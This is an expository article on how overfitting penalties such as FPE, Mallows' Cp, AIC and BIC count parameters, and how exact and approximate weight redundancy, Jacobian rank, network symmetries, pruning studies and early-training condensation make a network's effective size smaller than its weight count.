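# Effective network size and parameter count: how complexity penalties account for redundant weights

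## Why overfitting penalties count parameters

The effective number of parameters of a neural network measures how flexibly the network can fit its training data. It often differs from the parameter count, p, which is the number of adjustable weights. Statisticians want such a measure because a flexible model almost always does better on its training data than on new data, and the usual corrections for that gap grow with p. These corrections come from linear regression, where counting parameters gives exactly the right answer. Neural network researchers adopted them, along with the assumption that every weight adds separately to the network's flexibility. In a real network, several weights may have the same effect, and then p overstates how flexible the network is.

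### A small network and its errors

A network with one hidden layer computes its output in two steps. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the total through a fixed S-shaped curve g. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values, plus one more bias:

f(x) = v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼ g(wⱼ₀ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ)

Training can adjust every v and w, and "weights" usually refers to all of them, including the biases. With I inputs, each hidden unit has I input weights, a bias and an output weight. In *Prediction Risk and Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, the computer scientist John Moody (1994) gives the parameter count for H hidden units as p = 1 + H(I + 2).

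Suppose the targets are an unknown function of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². Training adjusts the weights to reduce the training error, the average squared error on the n training examples. A user of the network cares about the prediction risk, the expected squared error on new examples. The expected gap between test error and training error is called the optimism. Bradley Efron coined the term, according to *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*, the University of Michigan course notes for DATASCI 415.

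A model overfits when it follows the noise in its training examples and so predicts new ones badly. *Overfitting*, a chapter of the textbook Probability for Data Science, illustrates this with 20 points from a fourth-order polynomial, with added noise of standard deviation 0.1. A fourth-order fit to these points has a training error of 0.0063. A 50th-order fit has a training error of about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, effectively zero, but its curve drops off the plot near x = 0, where the correct value is about 0.

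The most direct way to detect overfitting is to keep some data back. In k-fold cross-validation, you divide the data into k parts, train k times with a different part left out each time, and average the errors on the omitted parts. Ten is a popular value of k (Warren Sarle, 2002, *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*). A network's training error usually has many local minima, so each retraining could end up in a different one. Moody's version therefore starts each retraining from the weights of the network trained on all the data, so that the estimate concerns that particular network. Both versions require k extra rounds of training. Much of the appeal of penalties is that a formula that needs only the training error takes almost no extra computation.

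Weight decay adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the sum of squared errors during training, which pulls the weights towards zero, more strongly as λ increases. The Jacobian, J, is a matrix with n rows and p columns that holds the derivative of each training output with respect to each weight. In linear regression, it is the table of inputs. The Hessian is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to the weights. It describes how sharply the objective curves as the weights change.

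### What one fitted parameter costs

The simplest model has one parameter, a constant fitted to n measurements of the same quantity, each with noise of variance σ². The best fit is the average, whose own error has variance σ²/n. Its expected squared error on a fresh measurement is therefore σ² + σ²/n. On the original measurements it is only σ² − σ²/n, because the average was fitted to them. Fitting one parameter has lowered the expected training error by σ²/n and raised the expected test error by the same amount.

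The general case works the same way. Let X be the n × p table of inputs, and let the targets be y = Xβ + ε, where ε is the noise. The least-squares predictions are Hy, with

H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

H is a projection: applying it twice changes nothing further, and it leaves Xβ alone. The predictions are therefore Xβ + Hε, the truth plus whatever part of the noise the model can reproduce. The training misses are (I − H)ε, where I is the identity matrix. Their expected sum of squares is σ² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of I − H. The trace of H equals the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX, which is a p × p identity matrix, so it is p. Hence

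expected training error = σ²(1 − p/n)

Now draw new targets at the same inputs, with fresh noise ε′. The misses are ε′ − Hε. The two noises are independent, so their squares simply add, and

expected test error = σ²(1 + p/n)

Geometrically, the noise has n independent directions, each with variance σ², and a model with p parameters can fit the noise in p of them. This removes pσ² from the training sum of squares. The fitted noise stays in the predictions and adds pσ² to the test sum. The average test error therefore exceeds the average training error by 2σ²p/n, which is the penalty. DATASCI 415's *Mallow's Cp derivation* reaches this result in a few lines by subtracting one error from the other before taking expectations.

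The polynomial example gives a rough check. A fourth-order polynomial has five coefficients, so with n = 20 and σ² = 0.01 the expected training error is 0.0075. The training error in the single sample was 0.0063, which is roughly the expected size.

The simple formula assumes that the test and training inputs are the same, which is restrictive. *The Effective Number of Parameters* (Moody, 1992) makes this assumption because the true distribution of inputs is usually unknown. Expected test error is higher at new inputs. If the p inputs are independent Gaussian variables, it is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), which is close to the simple formula when n is much larger than p and far above it when p approaches n.

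### Four criteria with one price, and a fifth that charges more

In 1969 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike wanted to know how many past values of a time series to use when predicting the next one. Akaike (1969), in *Fitting Autoregressive Models for Prediction*, defined the final prediction error (FPE) as the expected squared error when a model fitted to one series predicts another series from the same process. To estimate it, divide the training error by 1 − p/n, which recovers σ², and multiply by 1 + p/n:

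FPE = training error × (n + p)/(n − p)

Akaike tested final prediction error (FPE) on three real series of 511, 511 and 524 points, allowing up to 44 past values. FPE was lowest with 15, 13 and 5 past values, respectively.

Barron's predicted squared error (PSE), from 1984, is training error plus 2σ̂²p/n, where σ̂² is any reasonable estimate of the noise variance σ². With the estimate that Akaike used, PSE equals FPE. Colin Mallows, at Bell Laboratories, had already put the same rule on another scale. The statistic in *Some Comments on Cp* (Mallows, 1973) is the sum of squared training errors divided by σ̂², minus n, plus 2p. With the same σ̂², it ranks models exactly as PSE does. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is −2 times the maximised log-likelihood plus 2p, so it also works for models that predict probabilities. With Gaussian noise of known variance, −2 times the log-likelihood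 is the sum of squared errors over σ² plus a constant, so AIC is equivalent to Cp, as noted in lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU.

Schwarz (1978) derived the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* by asking which model is most probable given the data, rather than which one predicts best. For large n, the answer is the model that maximises the log-likelihood minus ½p log n, where Akaike subtracts p. The BIC penalty is larger than Akaike's once there are 8 or more observations, and the ratio between them keeps growing with n. On the squared-error scale, the BIC penalty is σ²p log n / n. Both penalties are proportional to p, the number of parameters.

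Mallows was wary of using Cp to select models automatically. With uncorrelated inputs and a large sample, picking the lowest Cp means keeping every term whose squared t-statistic exceeds 2, and a term whose true coefficient is zero passes that test about 16% of the time. When the true coefficients are all about 1.9 standard errors from zero, the rule gives 65% more prediction error than keeping every term. Choosing the best of many candidates also biases its estimated error downward, and the penalty 2σ²p/n does not correct for this.

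If p overstates a network's effective size, criteria that use it should choose networks that are too small. Sarle reports that AIC and FPE instead tend to overfit with neural networks, while BIC often works well. But Sarle is discussing versions that estimate the noise variance σ² from the model's own training error. That error shrinks as the network grows, so overfitting can look like low noise in the data. This probably explains a good part of the overfitting, with selection among many networks adding to it, so the overfitting is weak evidence about whether p is too high.

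### Sixty-one weights and a hundred examples

A network with 10 inputs and 5 hidden units has p = 1 + 5 × (10 + 2) = 61 parameters, made up of an output bias plus 10 input weights, a bias and an output weight for each hidden unit. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the penalty is 2 × 61/100 = 1.22, which is larger than the noise variance. If the rule held, a network able to represent the true function would have a training error of about 0.39 and a test error of about 1.61. A sixth hidden unit would raise the penalty by 0.24, so it would be worth adding only if it cut the training error by at least that much.

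| Hidden units | p | Penalty 2σ²p/n | BIC's price σ²p log n / n | FPE's factor (n + p)/(n − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 37 | 0.74 | 1.70 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 61 | 1.22 | 2.81 | 4.13 |
| 8 | 97 | 1.94 | 4.47 | 65.7 |
| 9 | 109 | 2.18 | 5.02 | −23.2 |

Sarle's rule of thumb is to use 30 training cases per weight, or 1,830 for the 61-weight network. With that many cases the penalty is only 0.067, so few people would dispute how the weights are counted, but the count matters when data are scarce.

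### Where a trained network breaks the rule

Moody gives four conditions under which FPE, PSE and similar estimates are right for a network, at least for large n. The noise must be independent and identically distributed across examples. The model must be unbiased, meaning roughly that some setting of the weights reproduces the true function and training ends up near it. Training must not use weight decay. And the model's nonlinearity must be negligible.

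A network trained on clean laboratory measurements may well satisfy the noise condition. The other condition rules out weight decay, which there is good reason to use. Moody showed that with any noise and a finite sample, some positive λ lowers the expected test error. The plain count then treats each weight as a full parameter, even though the decay restricts it. Mallows addressed this problem in 1973 for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, by replacing p in the formula with a sum of fractions between 0 and 1.

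Moody judges that practically every network fit violates at least one of two assumptions: that the model is unbiased and that its nonlinearity is negligible. In linear regression with fixed inputs, bias adds the same amount to the training and test errors, so the gap between them stays at 2σ²p/n. Barron extended the rule to nonlinear models by treating the network as linear in its weights near the trained values. The Jacobian J then replaces X, and the same derivation works with p columns. This is reasonable if the noise shifts the trained weights only slightly. If the network's outputs curve noticeably over that distance, the argument still holds when the model is unbiased and the curvature is quadratic. That exception does not cover a network that is both curved and biased, because its systematic errors enter the Hessian and change how far the weights move in response to noise.

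The derivation also requires XᵀX to have an inverse, which is not among the four conditions. Probability for Data Science states this requirement in its theorem, and Mallows assumes it in a footnote. If two columns of X are identical, the model can copy noise in only p − 1 directions, so the trace of H is p − 1 and the correct penalty is 2σ²(p − 1)/n. The plain parameter count would then be wrong even if all of Moody's conditions held. For a network, the corresponding requirement is that the columns of J be linearly independent, and training does not guarantee this.

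### When p reaches n

FPE fails first as the number of weights p approaches the number of examples n. With 97 weights and 100 examples, the training error has only three degrees of freedom, so the noise estimate has a standard deviation of about 80% of its mean, and FPE multiplies that estimate by nearly 2. At p = n, a linear model passes through every training point, so the training error is zero. The factor by which FPE multiplies the training error, (n + p)/(n − p), is infinite there, which leaves FPE undefined. When p exceeds n, the factor is negative.

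PSE remains defined when σ² is estimated from an outside source, but it overestimates test error when p exceeds n. A linear fit that passes through every training point has copied all the noise in the training data. Its expected test error at the same inputs is 2σ², one σ² from the copied noise and one from the fresh noise, whether p is 100 or 1,000. With p = 1,000 and n = 100, PSE would predict 20σ². So even in linear regression, the number used in the penalty should not exceed n.

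Test error climbs steeply as p approaches n, consistent with the Gaussian formula above, but it can fall again as p grows further, contrary to the extrapolation in *Probability for Data Science*. In this pattern, known as double descent, test error first falls as the parameter count grows, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit the training data perfectly, and then falls a second time. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the observation back at least to 1989 and reproduces it with both a plain linear model and a deep network. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) also reports that a perfect fit without regularisation can bring high test error at this threshold. Beyond it, many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and the usual form of least squares picks the one with the smallest weights.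 As p grows, this choice spreads the noise fitted from the training data over more weights, so less of it reaches the predictions at new points.

Network researchers saw signs of this early. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, Morgan and Bourlard remarked that feedforward networks had no counterpart to AIC, and studied the effect of size by experiment. They trained networks to recognise German speech sounds from 26,767 examples. A network with 20 hidden units, or slightly less than one weight per example, classified 62.7% of the test sounds correctly. With 200 hidden units, or 9.3 weights per example, the score was 59.6%. Increasing p tenfold, far past n, lowered the score by only about three points. They stopped training when the test score stopped improving, which slightly inflates the test scores, but the rates on a third, untouched set of data were not significantly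 different.

A second experiment, on artificial data with 64 training patterns, shows how much the stopping point mattered. The largest network, with 128 hidden units, scored 40.5% on new data after 5,000 passes through the training set and 28.1% after 10,000. Its parameter count p did not change, so a penalty that depends on p alone would have been the same both times.

The penalty is a multiple of σ²/n, and the problem seems to be the parameter count p rather than this form. Moody's Generalized Prediction Error keeps the form and changes only the count, and Bayesian methods have their own count. What number should replace p for a network with 61 weights, trained for a given time on a given set of 100 examples?

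## How several weights come to do the work of one

The parameter count overstates a network's effective size when some of the weights are redundant, meaning that you could change them together, or remove them, with little or no effect on the outputs. Some redundancy is exact and follows from the network's formula. More often it is approximate and depends on the trained weights and the data, so researchers have to measure it.

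### Exact redundancy in one hidden layer

In this example, the network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 61 weights uses tanh as its S-shaped curve, which rises from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Each hidden unit has 12 of the weights.

Suppose one unit's output weight is zero. The unit adds nothing to the output, whatever its input weights and bias are, so those 11 weights are redundant. The output weight still matters, because moving it away from zero changes the output.

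A unit whose 10 input weights are all zero has the same value for every input, so it adds a constant to the network's output. The output bias also adds a constant, so a single weight could replace the unit's bias, its output weight and the output bias.

Two hidden units with the same input weights and bias have the same value, h, for every input. If their output weights are v₁ and v₂, together they add v₁h + v₂h = (v₁ + v₂)h to the output, so only the sum of the output weights matters. With tanh, if one unit's input weights and bias are the negatives of the other's, the units have values h and −h, and only v₁ − v₂ matters. Such units, which compute the same function of the input up to a scale factor, are called duplicated hidden units.

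All of these cases require particular weight values, but networks built from ReLU units have a redundancy whatever their weights are. A ReLU unit outputs its total if the total is positive and zero otherwise. If you double its input weights and bias, its output doubles, and halving its output weight cancels the change. The same works for any positive factor, so each ReLU unit has one direction in weight space along which the network's output never changes. Tanh units lack this redundancy because doubling the total does not double its tanh.

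### Two tanh units with equal input weights

The smallest useful example has one input, two tanh units and no biases:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x)

The function v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x) has four weights. When w₁ = w₂ = w, it becomes (v₁ + v₂) tanh(wx), so v₁ and v₂ affect the output only through their sum. For example, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 2 give 3 tanh(wx), as do v₁ = 2.5 and v₂ = 0.5, or v₁ = 103 and v₂ = −100.

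The Jacobian shows how much is left. Its four columns are:

- for v₁: tanh(w₁x)
- for v₂: tanh(w₂x)
- for w₁: v₁x sech²(w₁x)
- for w₂: v₂x sech²(w₂x)

Here sech² is the derivative of tanh. At w₁ = w₂, the two columns for the output weights are identical, and the two columns for the input weights are multiples of each other. The Jacobian therefore has rank two, meaning it has two linearly independent columns. This assumes that w and at least one output weight are nonzero, and that the data include inputs of at least two different sizes. In the linear approximation, the fit can copy noise in only two directions, so the penalty would be 4σ²/n, while the raw count gives 8σ²/n.

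Two kinds of small change leave the outputs the same to first order. Raising v₁ and lowering v₂ by the same amount has no effect, however large the change. Raising w₁ in proportion to v₂ and lowering w₂ in proportion to v₁ can change the outputs at higher order, so rank two can understate what the network can do a little further away.

### Copies of a network

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the output unchanged because the order of a sum does not matter, so H units have H! equivalent orderings. In a tanh network, reversing the signs of a unit's input weights, bias and output weight also leaves the output unchanged, which gives 2ᴴ sign patterns. A tanh network therefore has H!·2ᴴ equivalent weight settings, or 120 × 32 = 3,840 with 5 hidden units.

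These copies do not reduce the number of weights that matter. They are separate points in weight space, and near each one training can adjust the weights in the same number of independent directions. The Jacobian has the same columns at every copy, apart from their order and some reversed signs, so its rank is the same.

A theorem about ReLU networks makes the difference precise. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, studied how many functions you need so that every function a network can compute, with weights of limited size, lies within a distance ε of one of them. Their upper bound is proportional to

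ε^−(p − H) / G

where H is the total number of hidden units and G is the number of ways to reorder units within their layers. A network with 4 inputs and two hidden layers of 4 units has p = 45, H = 8 and G = 4! × 4! = 576. Each time you halve ε, the bound grows by a factor of 2³⁷, where without rescaling it would grow by 2⁴⁵. Reordering divides the bound by 576 once, however small ε becomes. Only the exponent acts like a number of parameters, and a matching lower bound shows that it cannot be smaller. They also proved that, among well-behaved transformations of the whole weight space, reordering and rescaling are the only ones that preserve the function of every network.

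A network is reducible if a network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that a tanh network with one hidden layer is reducible exactly when it has a unit with zero output weight, a constant unit, or a pair of units whose input weights and biases are equal or opposite. If two irreducible networks of the same size compute the same function, they differ only in the order and signs of their hidden units. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, proved a similar result for tanh networks with several layers, under conditions that almost all choices of weights satisfy.

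Reducible networks are different, because their equivalent copies are connected by paths along which the function stays the same. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, described the full set of networks that compute the same function as a given one. In the two-unit example, the network can compute 3 tanh(x) with v₁ = 3, w₁ = 1 and v₂ = w₂ = 0. Raising w₂ to 1 has no effect because v₂ is zero. The two units are now duplicates, so the output weight can move gradually from the first to the second without changing the function. Once v₁ reaches zero, w₁ can be lowered to 0 as well, and the two units have swapped places.

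Farrugia-Roberts proved that a chain of straight segments like this connects any two equivalent reducible networks of the same size. Seven segments are enough if half the hidden units could compute the function. The proof uses an algorithm that folds constant units into the output bias, merges duplicates by combining their output weights, and blanks units whose output weight is zero. The algorithm then fixes the signs and sorts the units, which makes any two equivalent networks identical.

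Reducible networks occupy zero volume in weight space, so random starting weights will practically never produce one, but training sometimes does. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks with one to five hidden units on a two-input regression problem, from many random starting points, until they converged. Between 10% and 30% of runs ended with exactly duplicated units when the units had no biases, but almost none did when the units had biases, as they usually do. Exact duplicates are therefore probably rare in ordinary, fully trained networks.

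### Rank as a count

The ReLU redundancy is easier to check, because it is present at every setting of the weights. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one input, two hidden units and 7 weights, whose Jacobian has rank 5. You can confirm the rank by counting the numbers needed to describe the function, which consists of three straight pieces. Five are enough: the two breakpoints, the slopes of the two outer pieces and one height. The slope of the middle piece is the sum of the outer two.

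Deng and colleagues tested larger networks numerically. They drew random weights five times for each network, adjusted them so that the units switched on and off across the data, and computed the rank on 8p inputs. In every run, the rank was p minus the number of hidden units:

| Hidden layers (4 inputs) | p | Hidden units | Jacobian rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 45 | 8 | 37 |
| 16, 16, 8 | 497 | 40 | 457 |
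| 32, 32, 32, 16 | 2,817 | 112 | 2,705 |

Each unit loses one dimension however many weights it has, so the loss becomes minor as layers get wider. It falls from 18% of the weights in the smallest network to 4% in the largest.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a larger family of exact redundancies in their attention heads. Each head multiplies every word's representation by three weight matrices to produce queries, keys and values. The products of queries and keys determine how much of each word's value to mix in, and a fourth matrix turns the mixture into the head's output. The output depends on the query and key weights only through their product, so you can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and cancel the change by adjusting the key weights. The same is true of the value and output weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025)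 describes both redundancies.

An attention head of size d has 2d² redundant directions in its weights. If the representation has length m, the head's four matrices have 4dm weights, so the redundant share is d/(2m). With d = 64 and m = 768, that is 1/24, or about 4%. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) gives the same count for each head and adds a rotation of the representation that all the layers share.

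These numbers depend on the model's design. Many language models encode a word's position by rotating its queries and keys. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that this restricts how the query and key weights can change together without affecting the output, although each head can still scale its queries up and its keys down by the same factor. In Llama-style models, each hidden unit between the attention layers also has one free scale factor, much like a ReLU unit.

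Rank also depends on the data. If a ReLU unit is off for every training example, the Jacobian columns for its weights are all zero, so all its weights are redundant on those data, though they might not be on another data set. In *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2024) describe the rank on a set of inputs as "the local number of effective trainable parameters for the batch".

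### Weights that are almost redundant

Rank treats a column that is nearly a linear combination of the others as fully independent. For the two tanh units above, with v₁ = v₂ = 1 and inputs 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, the rank is two at w₁ = w₂ = 1. At w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 1.1 it is four, although the network is almost the same.

The eigenvalues μᵢ of JᵀJ, each of which belongs to one direction in weight space, describe the situation better. If you move the weights a small distance t in the direction for μᵢ, the sum of squared output changes over the training examples is t²μᵢ. For the separated units, the eigenvalues are about 5.8, 0.35, 0.002 and less than 0.00001. Two directions clearly affect the outputs, one barely does, and the other has almost no effect.

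In a network with four weights and eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0, a step of 0.1 in each direction produces a total squared change in the outputs of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0, respectively. The direction with eigenvalue 0 is exactly redundant. The direction with eigenvalue 1 is nearly redundant compared with the strongest one, since a step along it must be ten times as large to have the same effect.

Under ordinary least squares, this network has three effective parameters, because the weak direction counts as much as the other two. Noise with standard deviation σ moves the fitted weights by about σ/√μᵢ in each direction, which is 0.1σ, 0.32σ and σ for the three nonzero eigenvalues. The weights have to move further in the weak direction to fit the noise, and nothing in least squares prevents this, so each direction fits the same amount of noise, σ². A weak direction counts for less than a full parameter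 only if something limits how far the weights can move, such as weight decay or stopping training early.

Unlike ranks, eigenvalues also depend on how you scale the weights. If you double a ReLU unit's input weights and bias and halve its output weights, the network's outputs become twice as sensitive to the output weights and half as sensitive to the input weights and bias, so the eigenvalues change even though the function does not. Weight decay determines the scale, because the sum of squared weights for a given function is smallest when each unit's input weights and bias have the same sum of squares as its output weights.

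Two units with similar input weights are not necessarily redundant. In their larger experiments, on networks with biases, Martinelli and colleagues found many runs in which two units' input weights nearly converged while their output weights grew very large with opposite signs. Each pair multiplied a tiny difference between its units by a huge number, which approximates a derivative of the unit's curve, and no single unit could do this. Redundancy depends on the outputs, so the Jacobian is a better guide to it than a comparison of weights.

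### Redundant units in trained networks

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Frivolous Units*, measured how redundancy changes with width. They trained image classifiers, including versions of the standard AlexNet and ResNet designs, at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size. For each network they made two measurements:

- Prunable units: they switched off randomly chosen units and found how many could go before 20% of the network's predicted labels changed.
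- Redundant units: they counted how many units in a layer they could express as linear combinations of others, while still explaining 95% of the variation in the layer's activity.

When the width doubled, the numbers of prunable and redundant units each more than doubled, except for redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in a ResNet56 trained on random labels. The numbers of non-prunable and non-redundant units also increased with width, though more slowly. AlexNets that started from small random weights developed more prunable units, while those that started from larger ones developed more redundant units.

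Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found a more organised kind of redundancy in the last hidden layer. They kept a random group of neurons, switched off the rest without retraining, and measured the error. Above a certain size, a random group performed about as well as a whole network of that width. Such a group could also reconstruct the full layer's activity with only small errors that looked like independent noise. They called these groups clones. A clone needed at least about 50 neurons in a network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, 100 for the CIFAR-10 images, and 200 for CIFAR-100, which has more classes. The layers had 512, 512 and 1,024 neurons, so each held roughly 5 to 10 clones.

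Clones appeared only in networks that had reached zero training error and had trained with weight decay. In the CIFAR-10 network, training error reached zero after about 160 epochs (passes through the training data), and the clones were complete by about epoch 180. The same network trained without weight decay did not form them. Neither did a ResNet50 trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, even with 8,192 neurons in its last layer. Its training error was still about 8%.

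The part of a network needed for most of its accuracy can grow as the network is widened, which would not happen if extra width only added copies. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different widths, then repeatedly removed the smallest 2% of weights in every layer, without retraining, until accuracy had fallen by 5%. They called what remained the core. A standard network for handwritten digits had 266,200 weights and kept 43.3% of them, about 115,000. A network five times as wide had 1,931,000 weights and kept 32.2%, about 622,000, whereas a core of unchanged size would have been 6.0%. In ResNets the core's share hardly changed, at 53.1% for the standard width and 54.4% for twice that width.

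The fixed size of clones implies that a wide layer needs no more neurons than a narrower one, but the pruning results imply that it uses many more. Casper and colleagues found that the share of units that can be removed rises with width, which matches what Schoots and colleagues found in digit networks but not in ResNets.

Weight decay probably explains part of the conflict, since clones did not form without it and Schoots and colleagues did not use it. It is unlikely to explain all of the conflict, because Casper and colleagues found that it had only a modest effect on their trends.

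How weights are removed matters too. If a layer contains several copies of the same features, removing the smallest weights everywhere removes weights from every copy, which could lower accuracy even though one intact copy would have been enough. Schoots and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unlikely to find the best subnetwork of a given size. The core they report is therefore an upper limit on what the network needs, and the true core may grow more slowly.

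All three experiments measure how much of the network the finished function needs. A complexity penalty depends on how closely the network could fit noise, which can be quite different. You can remove a unit whose output weight is zero, but training could use that weight to fit noise, so the unit still adds one to the Jacobian's rank. Casper and colleagues also trained networks on random labels. Networks of standard width or wider fitted at least 99% of the labels, even though the number of redundant units still more than doubled with each doubling of width.

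The rank of the Jacobian on the training data is closer to what the penalty needs. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, tracked this rank as ReLU networks learned to recognise handwritten digits, and found that it fell. They also estimated that the highest rank the same weights could reach on any inputs stayed close to the parameter count. So most of the weights could still have separate effects on some inputs, but many of them did not on the images in the data set.

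### Redundancy in language models

Recent work has extended removal tests to transformers. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) reports that about half the parameters of conventional networks could be removed without loss of performance. In BERT-base, an older language model, deleting about 40% of the prunable units cut the parameters by 25–27%, and the smaller models remained competitive on several standard language tests. These figures somewhat overstate the redundancy of the original weights, because a pruned network's performance depended partly on how much recovery it had afterwards.

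*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines a group of six neurons, spread over several layers, that help a language model continue correctly after the word "an", which a vowel sound should follow. The experiment switched off all the other neurons in those layers, except those that are always active, and tested all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts. It measured how far the model's predictions for the next word moved from the original ones, with 0 meaning no change. The distance was 0.06 with all six neurons and 4.56 with none. One neuron alone reduced it to 0.68, and a pair that excluded that neuron reduced it to about 0.2. The neurons are partly interchangeable, but they are not duplicates and are not all in the same layer, so a search for units with equal input weights would miss this redundancy.

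Some neurons have no substitute. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports tests on 21 language models in which switching off as few as three neurons destroyed the model's ability to predict text. One of the models had 72 billion parameters and more than 1.1 billion neurons. The damage came suddenly rather than building up as more neurons were switched off. An average over all neurons hides such cases. Neurons this important should correspond to directions with very large eigenvalues, but each direction adds at most one to the number of parameters that fit noise, however large its eigenvalue.

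## Duplicated hidden units early in training

A network's redundancy changes as it trains and is often greatest at the start. Training usually begins from small random weights, which make a tanh unit almost a linear function of its inputs because tanh bends very little near zero. For example, tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, while tanh(1) is 0.76.

In the network with 10 inputs, 5 tanh units and 61 weights, suppose every unit's total is small on every training example. The output is then approximately

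f(x) ≈ (v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ₀) + Σᵢ (Σⱼ vⱼwⱼᵢ) xᵢ

which is a linear regression with a constant and 10 slopes. The 61 weights affect the output only through these 11 numbers, so the network starts out with about 11 usable parameters. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the penalty for 11 parameters is 0.22, while the raw count gives 1.22. Extra hidden units make no difference at this stage. A network with 50 units has 601 weights and still starts with about 11 usable parameters.

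The other 50 directions in weight space are only approximately redundant. When the totals are around 0.1, the nonlinear part of a typical Jacobian column is about 1% as large as the linear part, so the eigenvalues for those directions are thousands of times smaller. Training can make substantial use of them only after the weights have grown or after a very large number of steps.

A ReLU unit has a sharp bend where its total input is zero, and shrinking all its weights together leaves the bend in the same place, so the unit is nonlinear even when its weights are small. ReLU networks can still develop duplicate units early in training because of how gradient descent moves the weights.

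### Units that receive the same error signal

Let r be the error on a training example (the target minus the output) and zⱼ the total of unit j. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights of a tanh unit in proportion to these sums over the training examples:

- for vⱼ: Σ r tanh(zⱼ)
- for wⱼᵢ: vⱼ Σ r sech²(zⱼ) xᵢ

Two units with the same input weights, bias and output weight get the same changes at every training step, so they stay identical. If all 5 units start out identical, the network can only learn what a single unit could, however long it trains. It has 13 usable parameters, the output bias and one unit's 12 weights. This is one reason training starts from random weights. Different output weights alone are enough to separate two units. If the output weights are 1 and 2, the second unit's input weights move twice as far in the first step.

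Random weights stop hidden units from being exact duplicates, but the same errors r still drive every unit. Willamette University's course page *Growing and Pruning Networks* describes a consequence called the herd effect. In a task with two sub-tasks, A and B, where A causes most of the error, training pushes all the hidden units towards solving A. Once that error has fallen, B causes most of what remains, so all the units shift towards B and the error on A rises again. Random differences between the units eventually split the herd, but this may take a long time.

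Scott Fahlman's cascade correlation avoids duplicated hidden units by adding them one at a time. It trains each new unit's input weights so that the unit's value varies as closely as possible with the remaining error, freezes those weights, and then retrains the output weights. Only one unit learns its input weights at a time, so several units can't all adjust to the same error at once.

Willamette's account is informal and includes no measurements of the herd. For small weights, though, you can work out how a herd forms. While the outputs are still close to zero, the errors are almost equal to the targets and hardly depend on the weights. Let a be the vector Σ r x, with an entry for the bias as well as for each input. Every tanh unit then follows the same two equations:

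dw/dt = v a,  dv/dt = a·w

If u is the component of w along a, then v + u grows exponentially at rate |a|, v − u shrinks at the same rate, and the component of w perpendicular to a stays constant. Units whose v + u starts positive end up with w pointing along a, and the others end up with w pointing the opposite way. Since tanh is odd, all of them compute the same function up to a scale factor.

Hidden units line up more closely when their starting weights are smaller. Weights that start at about 0.001 have to grow roughly a thousandfold before the outputs matter, which leaves the units within about 0.06 degrees of a shared direction. Weights that start at 0.1 have to grow only tenfold, which leaves the units about 6 degrees from it.

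### Condensation and early alignment

Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, define condensation as the tendency of units in the same layer to form groups with similar outputs. The groups are few at first, and their number typically increases during training. Researchers have also studied this clustering under other names, including weight clustering, directional convergence and early alignment.

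In a basic demonstration, a network of 100 ReLU units with starting weights of around 0.0001 learns a function built from four ReLU pieces. The units soon gather in a few separate directions, except for those that are off for every training input, which never move. More directions appear later.

ReLU units that point in exactly the same direction are duplicates, whereas tanh units also need input weights of the same size.

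Xu and colleagues explain condensation by a symmetry. Swapping two units in a layer doesn't change the network's output, so all the units in the layer obey the same equation of motion. If that equation has only a few stable points, many units in a large layer must end up at the same one. The number of directions along which units gather early in training depends on the shape of the activation function near zero. Tanh units gather along one pair of opposite directions, as in the calculation above. Units with the activation x·tanh(x), which behaves like a parabola near zero, gather along two pairs.

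The same thing happens with ReLU units, although they are not linear near zero. The 2023 paper *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* follows 50 of them on a toy data set with two inputs. The units start small and point in many directions. By the end of the alignment phase, each is either inactive on all the data or close to one of two directions. The aligned units grow only after this phase, and the loss then drops sharply twice before it nears zero.

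*Compressive Sensing* (2026) shows a similar network whose units point in only three directions after 3,000 steps. The analysis of such cases sets the network's small outputs to zero, so each unit moves independently of the others, as in the two equations above.

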